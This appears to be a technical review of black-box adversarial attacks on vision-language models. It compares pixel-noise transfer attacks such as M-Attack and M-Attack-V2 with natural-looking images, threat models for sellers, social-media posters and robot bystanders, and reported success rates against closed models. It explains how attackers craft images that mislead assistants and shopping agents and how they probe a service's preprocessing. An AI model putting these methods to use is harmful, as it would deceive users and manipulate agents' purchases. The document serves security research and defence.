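# Black-box attacks on vision-language models with natural-looking images, compared with pixel perturbations

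## How images mislead a vision-language model, and the terms used

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can caption a photograph, read a scanned invoice or answer a question about a screenshot. An attacker who wants a wrong answer can use either of two methods. A pixel perturbation adds computed noise to the image's pixel values, usually so little that the picture looks much the same. A natural-image attack uses a picture that looks like an ordinary photograph or an ordinary edit, but whose content, lighting or context misleads the model. The model under attack is called the victim model.

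How an image looks is a separate question from what access the attacker needed to make it. An attacker can find some noise patterns by trial and error, without access to the model's internals, while some natural-looking images take heavy computation through a neural network to produce. The common view that pixel perturbations are a laboratory exercise because they need the victim's internals, and that natural-looking images are the practical threat, confuses the two questions.

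### From image file to answer

The network often receives an altered version of the image the user uploaded. According to Anthropic, its service first shrinks any image above a size limit, and its Claude models then process the image in blocks of 28 × 28 pixels. Each block counts as one visual token (a token is the unit in which a language model takes in its input). In Anthropic's example, a page scanned at 1075 × 1520 pixels would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, which is over the limit, so the service shrinks it to 924 × 1307 and adds an empty strip at the bottom to make the height a multiple of 28.

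Other systems cut large images into tiles. Cohere's *image inputs* documentation page describes tiles of 512 × 512 pixels plus one preview tile. *Qianfan-VL* (2025), a report on a family of VLMs, describes up to twelve tiles of 448 × 448 pixels plus a shrunken copy of the whole image. Alibaba's Qwen models once resized every image to a fixed size, but since Qwen2-VL the number of visual tokens has varied with the size of the image, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). Such processing particularly affects pixel perturbations. Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, so a noise pattern computed at one size is altered before it reaches the network, while a bus in a photograph stays recognisable.

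The image encoder then turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The best-known encoders belong to the CLIP family, which is trained to bring a picture's vector closer to the vector of its caption and move it away from those of other captions. A small projection network converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer projection network that compresses each 2 × 2 group of visual features into one token of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The visual tokens then join the question's tokens in the model's context, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL.

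The language model receives only the encoder's vectors, not the pixels. If noise moves the vectors of a dog photograph to where those of cat photographs usually lie, the language model cannot check the pixels to correct the mistake. A natural-looking image can cause the same kind of error, but it can also mislead the model when the vectors describe the scene quite accurately, if the scene itself suggests a wrong conclusion.

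### Adversarial examples and the noise budget

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for an image that the model handled correctly before someone changed it slightly. The narrow sense goes back to a 2013 experiment in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people could typically see no difference, but an image classifier gave the altered photographs new labels.

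In the narrow sense the attacker starts from an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and looks for a change δ:

x′ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The perturbation budget ε caps the L∞ norm of δ, which is the largest entry of |δ|. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, an attack can change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128.

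Within that limit, the attacker optimises a loss L, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from a reference text. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs one chosen output and so minimises the loss against that output. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so the attacker maximises the loss against the correct answer. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on VLMs, describes both versions this way. Targeted attacks are much harder because only one of the model's many possible wrong answers counts as success.

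The standard method of finding δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update as

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same small step α. The projection Π then moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. The attacker repeats this many times, and replaces the plus with a minus for a targeted attack. The older fast gradient sign method takes only one step.

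Such small changes suffice largely because their effects add up. If the loss is roughly linear near x, changing each pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and each contributes a small increase.

Mądry and colleagues also asked whether a cleverer use of gradients could outperform PGD. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much stronger examples. Their evidence comes from small classifiers of digits and objects, so the conjecture may not hold for VLMs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard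 benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

### What the budget tells about visibility

Engineers measure how closely a distorted image matches its original by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where a higher figure means a closer match. For ordinary 8-bit images it is

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

where r is the root-mean-square change in pixel value. Suppose an attack spends its full budget on every pixel. Then r equals the budget, and ε = 16/255 gives 20 · log₁₀(255/16), or about 24 dB. A budget of 8/255 gives about 30 dB and one of 4/255 about 36 dB, because each halving adds 6 dB.

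These figures are minimums. Noise spread evenly between −ε and +ε has a root-mean-square value of ε/√3, which adds nearly 5 dB, so such an attack at 16/255 would measure about 29 dB. Lossy compression of 8-bit images typically gives 30 to 50 dB. A full-budget attack at 16/255 is therefore a good deal noisier than an ordinary compressed photograph, while one at 4/255 falls within the usual range. In *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran several earlier noise attacks at 16/255 and found notable noise in enlarged details of the results, so noise at that budget is not always imperceptible.

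In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) tested how well such numbers match what people see. They applied six attacks at five strengths each to twelve photographs, which made 360 images. They showed each image beside its original to 18 volunteers, who rated the damage on a scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". PSNR tracked the average ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.962. The L∞ norm, which is the quantity that ε limits, had a correlation of only 0.517, the weakest of all the measures they tested. It matched the ratings poorly because it records only the largest change to any pixel value, and the six attacks distributed their changes differently.

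The good result for PSNR applies narrowly, because the distortions were all adversarial noise and ranged from invisible to gross. Almost any sensible measure will correlate with human judgement over so wide a range. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports tests on people with much smaller changes. The results suggest that "small" should not be defined by any pixel norm, or by the more elaborate similarity measures also tested. The paper also surveys 32 papers on attacks, of which 27 used pixel norms. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had.

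PSNR is not a reliable measure of visible change when the edit is something other than noise. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel value by 255 and lowers the PSNR to 0 dB, yet the picture looks the same. Gilmer and colleagues note that for most photographs, a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but large in any pixel norm. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes that removing a few important edges can change what people perceive while the change in the norm stays small. Comparing a noisy image with a relit or restaged one therefore requires human observers, because neither ε nor PSNR can serve as a common scale.

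### What the attacker can reach

With white-box access, the attacker has the victim's weights and can compute gradients through the whole model, from the answer back to the pixels. With grey-box access, the attacker has only part of the model, usually the image encoder. This is realistic because developers reuse encoders. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 open VLMs in a table, and nine of them use one of two encoders, CLIP's ViT-L or EVA's ViT-g. An attacker who has the right encoder can work without running the language model, by finding noise that brings the altered image's vector close to the vector of another picture. However, some developers train a borrowed encoder further. The Qwen3-VL team did this with the published weights of SigLIP-2, so the public encoder is similar but not identical to the one in use.

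In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the victim model's internals and sees at most its answers. This leaves two kinds of attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an image using surrogates, which are open models that stand in for the victim, and then sends it to the victim in the hope that the victim will make the same mistake. Experiments are needed to show how often this works on closed commercial models. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends images to the victim and uses its answers to adjust them.

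Even for pixel noise, an attacker can query the model instead of using its gradients. Liu and colleagues describe two ways to do this. SimBA tries random changes to the pixels and keeps those that raise the loss, while the second method estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs along random directions. Both need a numerical score to improve, but a VLM behind an interface may return only text. The attacker can then use a separate text encoder to compare the answer with the text they want, and treat the similarity as the score. This takes many queries, and Guo and colleagues criticise AttackVLM, an earlier method that estimates gradients from a VLM's outputs, for that reason.

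Papers differ in how they label these attacks. Dai and colleagues classify surrogate-based attacks as black-box, while Liu and colleagues list surrogates among grey-box tools. The first usage is more exact, since a surrogate contains nothing that the attacker took from the victim. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. These rates also need care, because each study decides what counts as that result.

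### Images that look ordinary

The idea of dropping the noise limit took shape in 2018, when Song, Kushman and colleagues defined an unrestricted adversarial example in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* as any realistic image on which the classifier and human judgement disagree. Small-noise examples are a subset of this much larger class. The researchers used a generative adversarial network, a model that produces new images, and searched its inputs for ones that produced handwritten digits a given classifier would misread. One classifier had a mathematical guarantee that noise within a set limit could fool it on at most 5.8% of digits. The generated digits all fooled this classifier, but people recognised 88.8% of them as the digit intended. This did not break the guarantee, which covered only noise added to existing images.

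*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest. Defenders would submit models that tell birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure. Attackers could submit any image, and would win if every human judge called it, say, an unambiguous bird while the model confidently answered "bicycle". Human judges had to decide the right answer because attackers did not have to start from a labelled image.

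An unrestricted adversarial image need not look natural. An image covered in obvious noise would have been a valid entry as long as the judges could still name the object. Another 2018 proposal, by Hosseini and Poovendran, shifted the hue and saturation of whole photographs, and *Demiguise Attack* (2021) counts it among methods whose results look unrealistic and are easy to notice. In a natural-image attack, a person who sees the image should also take it for a real one, which is close to what Gilmer and colleagues call a "non-suspicious input". Readable text in a picture can look ordinary in this sense, and when a VLM treats such text as an instruction, the attack is called a visual prompt injection.

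That condition does not depend on the attacker's access to the model. Song and colleagues steered their generator with the gradients of the classifier they were attacking. For VLMs, Guo and colleagues similarly steer a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise step by step. At each step they adjust the picture with gradients from surrogate CLIP encoders, so that it still looks natural while its vector moves towards that of a chosen target image. This is a transfer attack that can be used against a closed model, but it depends on gradients as fully as PGD does.

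The rules of Brown and colleagues' contest also separated an image's appearance from the attacker's access to the model. The main phase allowed images of any appearance and gave attackers the complete code and weights of every defence. The warm-up included two attacks that optimise pixel noise with black-box access only. Their list of ways to fool a classifier also includes guessing what kind of image the model will get wrong and then checking, which requires neither noise nor gradients.

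## What an attacker of a deployed system knows and controls

Whether an attack is practical depends on the attacker's circumstances, which a threat model describes. Gilmer and colleagues build theirs from the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system and the changes they can make to the input. For a deployed VLM, the threat model must also cover who or what inspects the image. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) includes inspection in its definition of success. An attack meant to mislead a user succeeds only if the model's answer serves the attacker and the exchange still looks normal to that user.

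An attacker's goal can be loose, such as getting a product recommended, or strict, such as making an agent (a VLM that can act, for instance by clicking or buying) issue one exact command. Two existing gradient-based transfer attacks had success rates of 0% on the strict goals set in *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026). Attackers also differ in whether they know the model's weights, how the service resizes images and what the user will ask, and in whether they ever see the answer.

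### A seller, a stranger and a bystander

An attacker may be a seller who wants a shopping agent to pick a particular product. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) assumes that the seller fully controls that product's photo but cannot change the platform's code or competitors' photos. The seller may also control the text beside the photo. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025), the attacker rewords the description without adding false information and sees only the agent's final responses.

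The seller can guess the buyer's request fairly well, since most requests amount to choosing among similar goods. The photo's position on the agent's screen is harder to guess. Qian and Kang's attack needs that position because it optimises the screen coordinates that the agent will click, so they assumed that the merchant has the screenshot or a stable page template. They acknowledge that this is more than a merchant who only uploads a photo would have. With that information, their noise made three closed models from 2024 choose the expensive item in 35% to 41% of 200 scenarios, compared with about 80% for white-box agents. Shoppers and platform staff may look at the photo, perhaps only after a complaint. Zhang and colleagues therefore require it to pass as a routine submission, so that the seller can deny having manipulated it.

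An attacker who posts an image on a social network controls the whole picture but often not the question, because another user asks the assistant about it. To work out how this limits the attacker, Zhang and colleagues define a "perception oracle", an imaginary attacker who can show people one picture and the model another. Noise that changes what the model perceives can never achieve more than this oracle could. If a user asks who died today, no picture will make an honest model with access to current news name a living person. An attacker who also writes the question can overcome this limit. The researchers added noise to an image of a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death so that a model would see a portrait of a living billionaire instead, then asked Grok, the assistant on X, who it was. Grok named the man in the portrait, and a reader who sees the headline would think he was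 the billionaire who had died.

An attacker has more to guess when the target is an agent that operates a computer. The image patches in *MIP against Agent* (2025) are meant to work with user requests, screen layouts and agent components that the attacker has not seen. On a social network, people normally see both the picture and the model's answer. When Zhang and colleagues made Grok mistake worn-out, unbranded shoes for Nike Air Jordans, its reply named Air Jordans, which could have alerted an attentive user.

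Someone who places an object in front of a robot's camera can change the scene but cannot set the pixel values, which depend on distance, angle and light. This attacker therefore cannot add a chosen perturbation δ to the image or keep the change under a budget ε. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) found that physical adversarial objects came close to the attacker's goal in some video frames and lost their effect in others. The paper suggests treating such inconsistency as a possible sign of attack.

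Researchers make different assumptions about what this attacker knows. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) assumes someone who knows little more than the system's name, cannot send it queries and does not know what its user will ask. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) assumes a black-box attacker who can observe a robot's actions, trajectories or numerical scores, and calls this the most realistic threat to deployed robots. A bystander can watch a robot move but is unlikely to see its internal scores. Passersby might notice the object an attacker places, but they have little reason to suspect an ordinary poster or sign.

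### The argument that white-box attacks are impractical

Critics of pixel perturbations argue that an outside attacker lacks information these attacks depend on. Computing a perturbation with PGD requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret for their leading models. The attacker also does not know how the service will resize or crop the image, or what the user will ask. The attacker cannot easily get this information by trial and error, because a service can limit and log queries.

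The premise that an attacker lacks the model's weights is false for open models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes full access to the image encoder, and justifies this by noting that many competitive VLMs are public, including Qwen-VL, Granite-Vision and Phi-Vision. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) uses white-box access in a mock web shop to attack models that anyone can download, such as Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. But public weights help an attacker only if the target runs that model, and a shop or a robot maker need not say which model it uses.

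An attacker cannot see a closed model's weights, but can sometimes mislead it with pixel noise computed on a public surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues computed their noise entirely on public CLIP encoders, and it misled closed models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They attribute this to low-level visual representations that different models share.

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) give reasons to doubt that surrogates work in general. When they first tried to attack commercial services, they did not know how to train a suitable surrogate. A surrogate may differ from the victim in the source of its training data, its architecture, and the balance between classes. That makes eight possible combinations of matches and mismatches, and the attacker does not know which one applies. Across 13,000 tests, mismatches reduced the attacks' success by a non-negligible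 amount. The models were small two-way classifiers for tasks such as telling cats from dogs, with 10,000 images in each dataset. The result is weak evidence about VLMs, which often share encoders and for which "class balance" has no obvious meaning.

Unknown preprocessing is a smaller obstacle, because some companies, including Anthropic, publish the details, and an attacker can discover others. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes a simple check for cropping, in which the attacker puts high-contrast marks or short strings along the edges of an image and asks the model to describe them. If the service crops the image, some marks will be missing from the answer. Attackers can also prepare for processing they have not identified. Qian and Kang randomly resized and padded the image while computing the noise, which favours patterns that still work after such changes. The bystander near the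 robot has no way to submit an image and so can do neither.

The user's question matters less when an attack changes how the model encodes the image, because the encoder does not use the question. An image of a watch whose vectors resemble those of a Rolex may therefore mislead the model on many questions about watches. Some questions still defeat the attack. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a news article so that Grok named the wrong man as its subject, but when they asked what the article said about the person, Grok read the headline and identified the right man. Not knowing the question also hinders attackers who add no noise, since a photograph staged to make a small box look large will not mislead a user who asks only about the box's colour.

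Query limits do hinder attackers who rely on trial and error. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of a system's software and models. They recommend that a system stop answering after several wrong inputs, and cite a method for detecting queries used to estimate gradients. A transfer attack largely avoids both measures, since the attacker might send the victim only one image. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can test images beforehand through the model's API or a private social media account.

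Query limits also restrict anyone searching for misleading natural images, though some crude edits need few attempts. Gilmer and colleagues drew randomly placed lines across handwritten digits to fool a classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist noise. The median number of queries before an error was six.

### When does an attacker need an unnoticeable change?

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues questioned an assumption made in well over fifty papers on defences: that the attacker gets a random starting image and may change it only slightly. They asked which real attackers work under that rule, and distinguished five sets of rules by what the attacker may submit.

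| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing broadcast that must get past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for real | A recording that commands a voice assistant while its owner listens |
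| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Email spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research", Gilmer et al. could not find a product or service whose attackers needed the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original. A subtle change can be useful, because it makes the attack easier to deny or lets it go on for longer, but an attacker who cannot manage one can make a larger change or start from a different image. Their best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers often warned that someone could alter a sign slightly to confuse a self-driving car, but anyone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag on it without knowing anything about machine learning.

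They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets an ordinary image wrong. It succeeds as often as the model errs, and several defences against noise made models err more often on ordinary images. On this view, hardening a model against pixel perturbations can make it easier to fool with natural images.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, partly dissented in it, arguing that for security the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them between models. Pixel noise does well by this standard, since the fast gradient sign method finds errors in most undefended models in a single step. A photograph that misleads one model may not mislead any other.

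Evtimov and colleagues agreed with the main argument after a team with full access reviewed deployed systems with millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make small changes to the pixels a model receives, and do not have to keep their changes small. They made an exception for cloud services that receive images directly from customers. The seller and the stranger are close to that exception because they upload their own files, although the platform may compress or resize those files. The review also predates the VLM products discussed here.

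Zhang and colleagues answer Gilmer's question with the example of an assistant that people trust. If a user asks ChatGPT whether a photograph of the Moon landing is genuine, the attack works only if the user sees the familiar picture and has no sign that the model misidentifies it. This is a good reason to keep the changes small, but they don't have to be imperceptible, because the user has no original to compare. The researchers concede that their noise can leave visible features even at ε = 4/255 or 8/255. They raised ε to 32/255 for pictures of medicine boxes, where the model could read the printed name. They also point out that the attack can succeed even if it deceives only some of the people who see it.

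Their cases therefore fit the rules for content-preserving and non-suspicious images. Gilmer's specific finding still holds, but it is now much harder to doubt that small noise has some use in a real attack. Noise even has an advantage over natural edits here, because the attacker needs the image to remain the same famous photograph.

### What practitioners report about access

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) examines how often outsiders have the access that attacks require, by surveying people who build AI systems. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered all or part of an anonymous 43-question questionnaire. The researchers recruited them through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and did not send it to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Each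 respondent described one project and said whether third parties could access its training data, model weights, inputs and outputs.

For 4.1% of respondents, outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. For another 34.6%, outsiders could submit inputs but not obtain the model. For 7.4% of respondents, outsiders could submit inputs but not see any output, so an attacker would never see the result of an attempt.

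The questionnaire also asked how many queries an outsider could make. The researchers compared the answers with the minimum number of queries each of eleven published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries an outsider can make | Respondents | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
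| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few real systems set their query limit in the range that most published attacks need, because systems tended to allow either very few queries or any number. An attack that needs several hundred queries would still work on every system with a higher limit, so the mismatch is less severe than it looks. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on transfer and on attacks with fewer than 100 queries, and they link this to an earlier position paper's claim that real attackers do not compute gradients.

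The 4.1% figure comes from about eleven people. The researchers give a margin of error of around 6 percentage points, which is the value for a share near one half. For a share this small, the usual formula gives

1.96 × √(0.041 × 0.959 / 271) ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4 points either way. That calculation assumes a random sample, however, and these respondents were volunteers. Missing answers may also have lowered the figure, because an incomplete reply could not count as a vulnerable system.

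The figure also leaves out grey-box access. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) said they further trained a third party's model. Someone who does this and keeps the result private would truthfully report that outsiders cannot obtain the model, even if anyone can download the original.

A survey of practitioners can show how often the conditions for an attack exist in the projects they know, but not whether the attack would work or whether anyone has tried it. Each project also counts once, so a small company's internal tool has the same weight as an assistant with millions of users.

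The projects also differed from VLMs in input size. Just over half had inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, whereas a small colour photograph has about 150,000. The survey therefore supports the general claim that outsiders rarely have a company's weights, but it provides little evidence about the services that the seller and the stranger would attack, most of which accept images from anyone.

### When natural appearance matters

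Natural appearance matters when a person sees the image in time to prevent the harm and could recognise that something is wrong with it. People nearly always see the stranger's picture in time, because the harm is that they believe the answer they read beside it. The buyer sees the seller's photo in time if the agent shows its choice before paying. If the agent buys unattended, the photo only has to look natural enough to withstand a later complaint, and a seller who expects to close the account by then may not care. Passers-by will see the bystander's object, but few of them know what should be near the robot, so most are unlikely to recognise that something is wrong.

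If a system filters images for noise, an attacker has to avoid the pixel patterns the filter detects. The filter does not test whether a scene is plausible, and an image that looks natural to people can still contain those patterns, as the gradient-guided diffusion images of Guo and colleagues might. A staged photograph straight from a camera contains no computed noise. The order of events also matters. Gilmer and colleagues note that if an attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train a model against them. This applies to fixed recipes for natural-looking edits as much as to those for noise.

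When an agent processes hundreds of listings with no filter and nobody watching, an image covered in obvious noise is as useful to an attacker as a convincing photograph. The attacker can choose whichever is easier to make and more likely to work on the model.

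## Experiments with pixel perturbations against closed models

In 2025 and 2026, several teams computed pixel noise on open surrogate models and measured how often it misled closed VLMs. Attacks meant to make the model describe a different picture from the one people see succeeded more than 90% of the time on some models.

### How noise transfers between encoders

The attacker chooses a source photograph x, which people will see, and a target image t, which shows what the victim should describe. The attack then looks for the noise δ that maximises

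average over surrogates f of cos( f(x + δ), f(t) ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here f(x) is the vector that a surrogate encoder produces for an image x. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker raises the average step by step with a gradient method such as PGD. If x shows a bird and t shows a rusty boat, after enough steps the surrogates map the bird photograph close to photographs of rusty boats, although people still see a bird.

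This calculation doesn't involve the victim. The attack succeeds if the victim's encoder also places the altered photograph near the boats, because the language model then receives vectors that represent a boat. This is plausible because encoders trained on large collections of captioned pictures learn to recognize many of the same objects. Averaging over several surrogates helps exclude noise that exploits a peculiarity of only one.

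### Why M-Attack compares parts of pictures

Early attacks of this kind usually failed on closed models. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several at ε = 16/255. On GPT-4o, AttackVLM succeeded in 2% of attempts, SSA-CWA in 9% and AnyAttack in 42%. In the failed images, the noise was spread almost evenly and contained no clear details. The models often described these images in vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract". They did so in 21% of SSA-CWA's failures on GPT-4o and 75% of its failures on Gemini 2.0.

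The researchers' own method, M-Attack, applies the same formula to parts of the photograph. At each step it takes a random crop of the altered photograph, enlarges it to full size and moves the crop's vector towards that of the target image or a crop of the target. Each region therefore has to resemble the target on its own. Successive crops overlap, which keeps pushing the middle of the photograph towards the same content, while the areas outside the overlap pick up different details.

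The team also compared whole images with whole images. This version reached the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the closed models. The noise had overfitted, which means it suited the surrogates so closely that it worked poorly on other models. Cropping the source photograph prevents much of this, but cropping the target makes little difference. Using one surrogate instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

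For the main test, Li and colleagues took 100 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and paired each with a target image. The victim model captioned the altered photograph and the target, and a language model rated how similar the two captions were. A rating above 0.3 counted as a success. At 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of the pairs with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% with the reasoning model o1 and 78% with Gemini 2.0. It did much worse on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (37%). Reasoning made little difference, probably because these models reasoned only in text, after the encoder had made the mistake.

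The 0.3 threshold is lenient. The researchers also labelled each target by hand with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and counted how many the victim model's caption matched. GPT-4o's captions matched at least one keyword for 82% of the images, but all of them for only 13%. So a 95% success rate means that the model nearly always described something related to the target, but seldom the complete scene.

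*VCP-Attack*, by Zhao, Du and colleagues, reports similar rates with a different method. The attack pulls the altered image's vector towards several examples of the target and pushes it away from the source. It also restricts the noise to a small set of directions that carry meaning for the encoder. At 16/255, it succeeded in 94.2% of attempts on seven open models and 83.1% on three proprietary ones. The rate on GPT-4o was 95.6%, so if the proprietary average weights the three models equally, Claude and Gemini would have averaged about 77%. The evaluation covered only image captioning.

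### What M-Attack-V2 changed

The M-Attack team then found a weakness in its own method. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients from successive steps and found that they barely agreed, even on pixels that both crops covered. Even with the target held fixed, the cosine similarity of the gradients fell below 0.1 once the overlap dropped under 80% of the crops' combined area. Much of each step was therefore close to random, although the attack still made progress.

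This happens because these encoders are usually vision transformers, which cut an image into a fixed grid of square patches. Moving the crop by a few pixels changes what every patch contains and therefore how the patches influence one another, which alters the gradient everywhere. Cropping the target adds a second problem, since a crop that shows only background gives the attack a different goal for that step.

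M-Attack-V2 deals with the first problem by averaging the gradients from several crops at every step. Write each gradient as a part μ that all crops share plus a part that depends on the crop. If the crop-dependent parts have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then averaging K crops leaves a variance of at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

provided the correlation does not depend on how large the gradients are. With four crops and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.25σ² + 0.075σ², or about a third of the original variance. More crops shrink the first term towards zero, but the second approaches ρσ², so the benefit levels off.

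For the second problem, the attack keeps the target image nearly whole and adds a few others with similar content, which together give a steadier description of the content the victim model should recognize. It also carries gradients over from earlier steps and uses four surrogates instead of three. The similarity between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2. On GPT-6 Luna, removing the averaging reduced success from 58% to 44%, and removing the extra target images as well reduced it to 32%. Without the carried-over gradients, success fell by 12 points on GPT-6 Luna but rose by 2 on GPT-6 Astra.

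### Results on the models of 2026

The team tested both versions on six closed models from 2026, including OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. All the rates below use a budget of 16/255 and the 0.3 threshold.

| Victim | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
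| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

The results for 1,000 pairs are more reliable than those for 100, because a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 pairs and about 10 points with 100. Results also vary between the paper's smaller tests. For what appears to be the same setting, the reported success rates are 76%, 72% and 58% on GPT-6 Luna, and 60%, 69% and 68% on GPT-6 Astra. The researchers used the models' default sampling, which can produce different answers for the same image, and this may explain part of the variation. M-Attack-V2 consistently outperformed M-Attack on the GPT-6 models, so the ranking is more reliable than any single success rate.

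The GPT-6 models ran at a low reasoning setting. More reasoning may not have helped them resist the attack, since M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-5 in 100%, 96% and 99% of attempts at its low, medium and high settings. OpenAI's o3 can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons, but the attack succeeded on it in 98% of attempts. The model sometimes flagged an area of the altered picture as uncertain and inspected it, yet its final answer stayed close to the target. The Claude and Gemini models in the table are from the Sonnet and Flash lines, which are not the largest in their families.

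Newer models are not consistently harder to mislead. M-Attack succeeded in 95% of attempts on GPT-4o and at most 40% on GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that something in OpenAI's newer models resists this noise better. On Claude, however, its success rate rose from 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tests used different judges, which could explain small differences but probably not changes this large. The companies do not publish enough about their encoders to show the cause. Attackers and companies therefore cannot assume they know whether an attack will still work on the next release.

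The perturbation budget greatly affects results against most victim models, as these rates for M-Attack (first three rows) and M-Attack-V2 (last four) show.

| Victim | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
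| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

Most of the headline attack success rates in this field are for perturbations of 16/255, where the noise is easiest to see. Even so, participants in the team's small study identified only 42% of the altered images. At 4/255, where the distortion is within the range of ordinary image compression, the attack misleads only Grok 4.7 among these models more than half the time.

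### Using a model's answers to decide where the noise goes

M-Attack uses the surrogates to determine which parts of a photograph matter, but the victim may depend on other parts. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) addresses this with an attack called VISTA, which covers one region of the photograph at a time with a grey square and asks a VLM about the result. If the answers change a lot, or shift easily towards the target, the attack allows more noise in that region. VISTA still computes the noise on open encoders.

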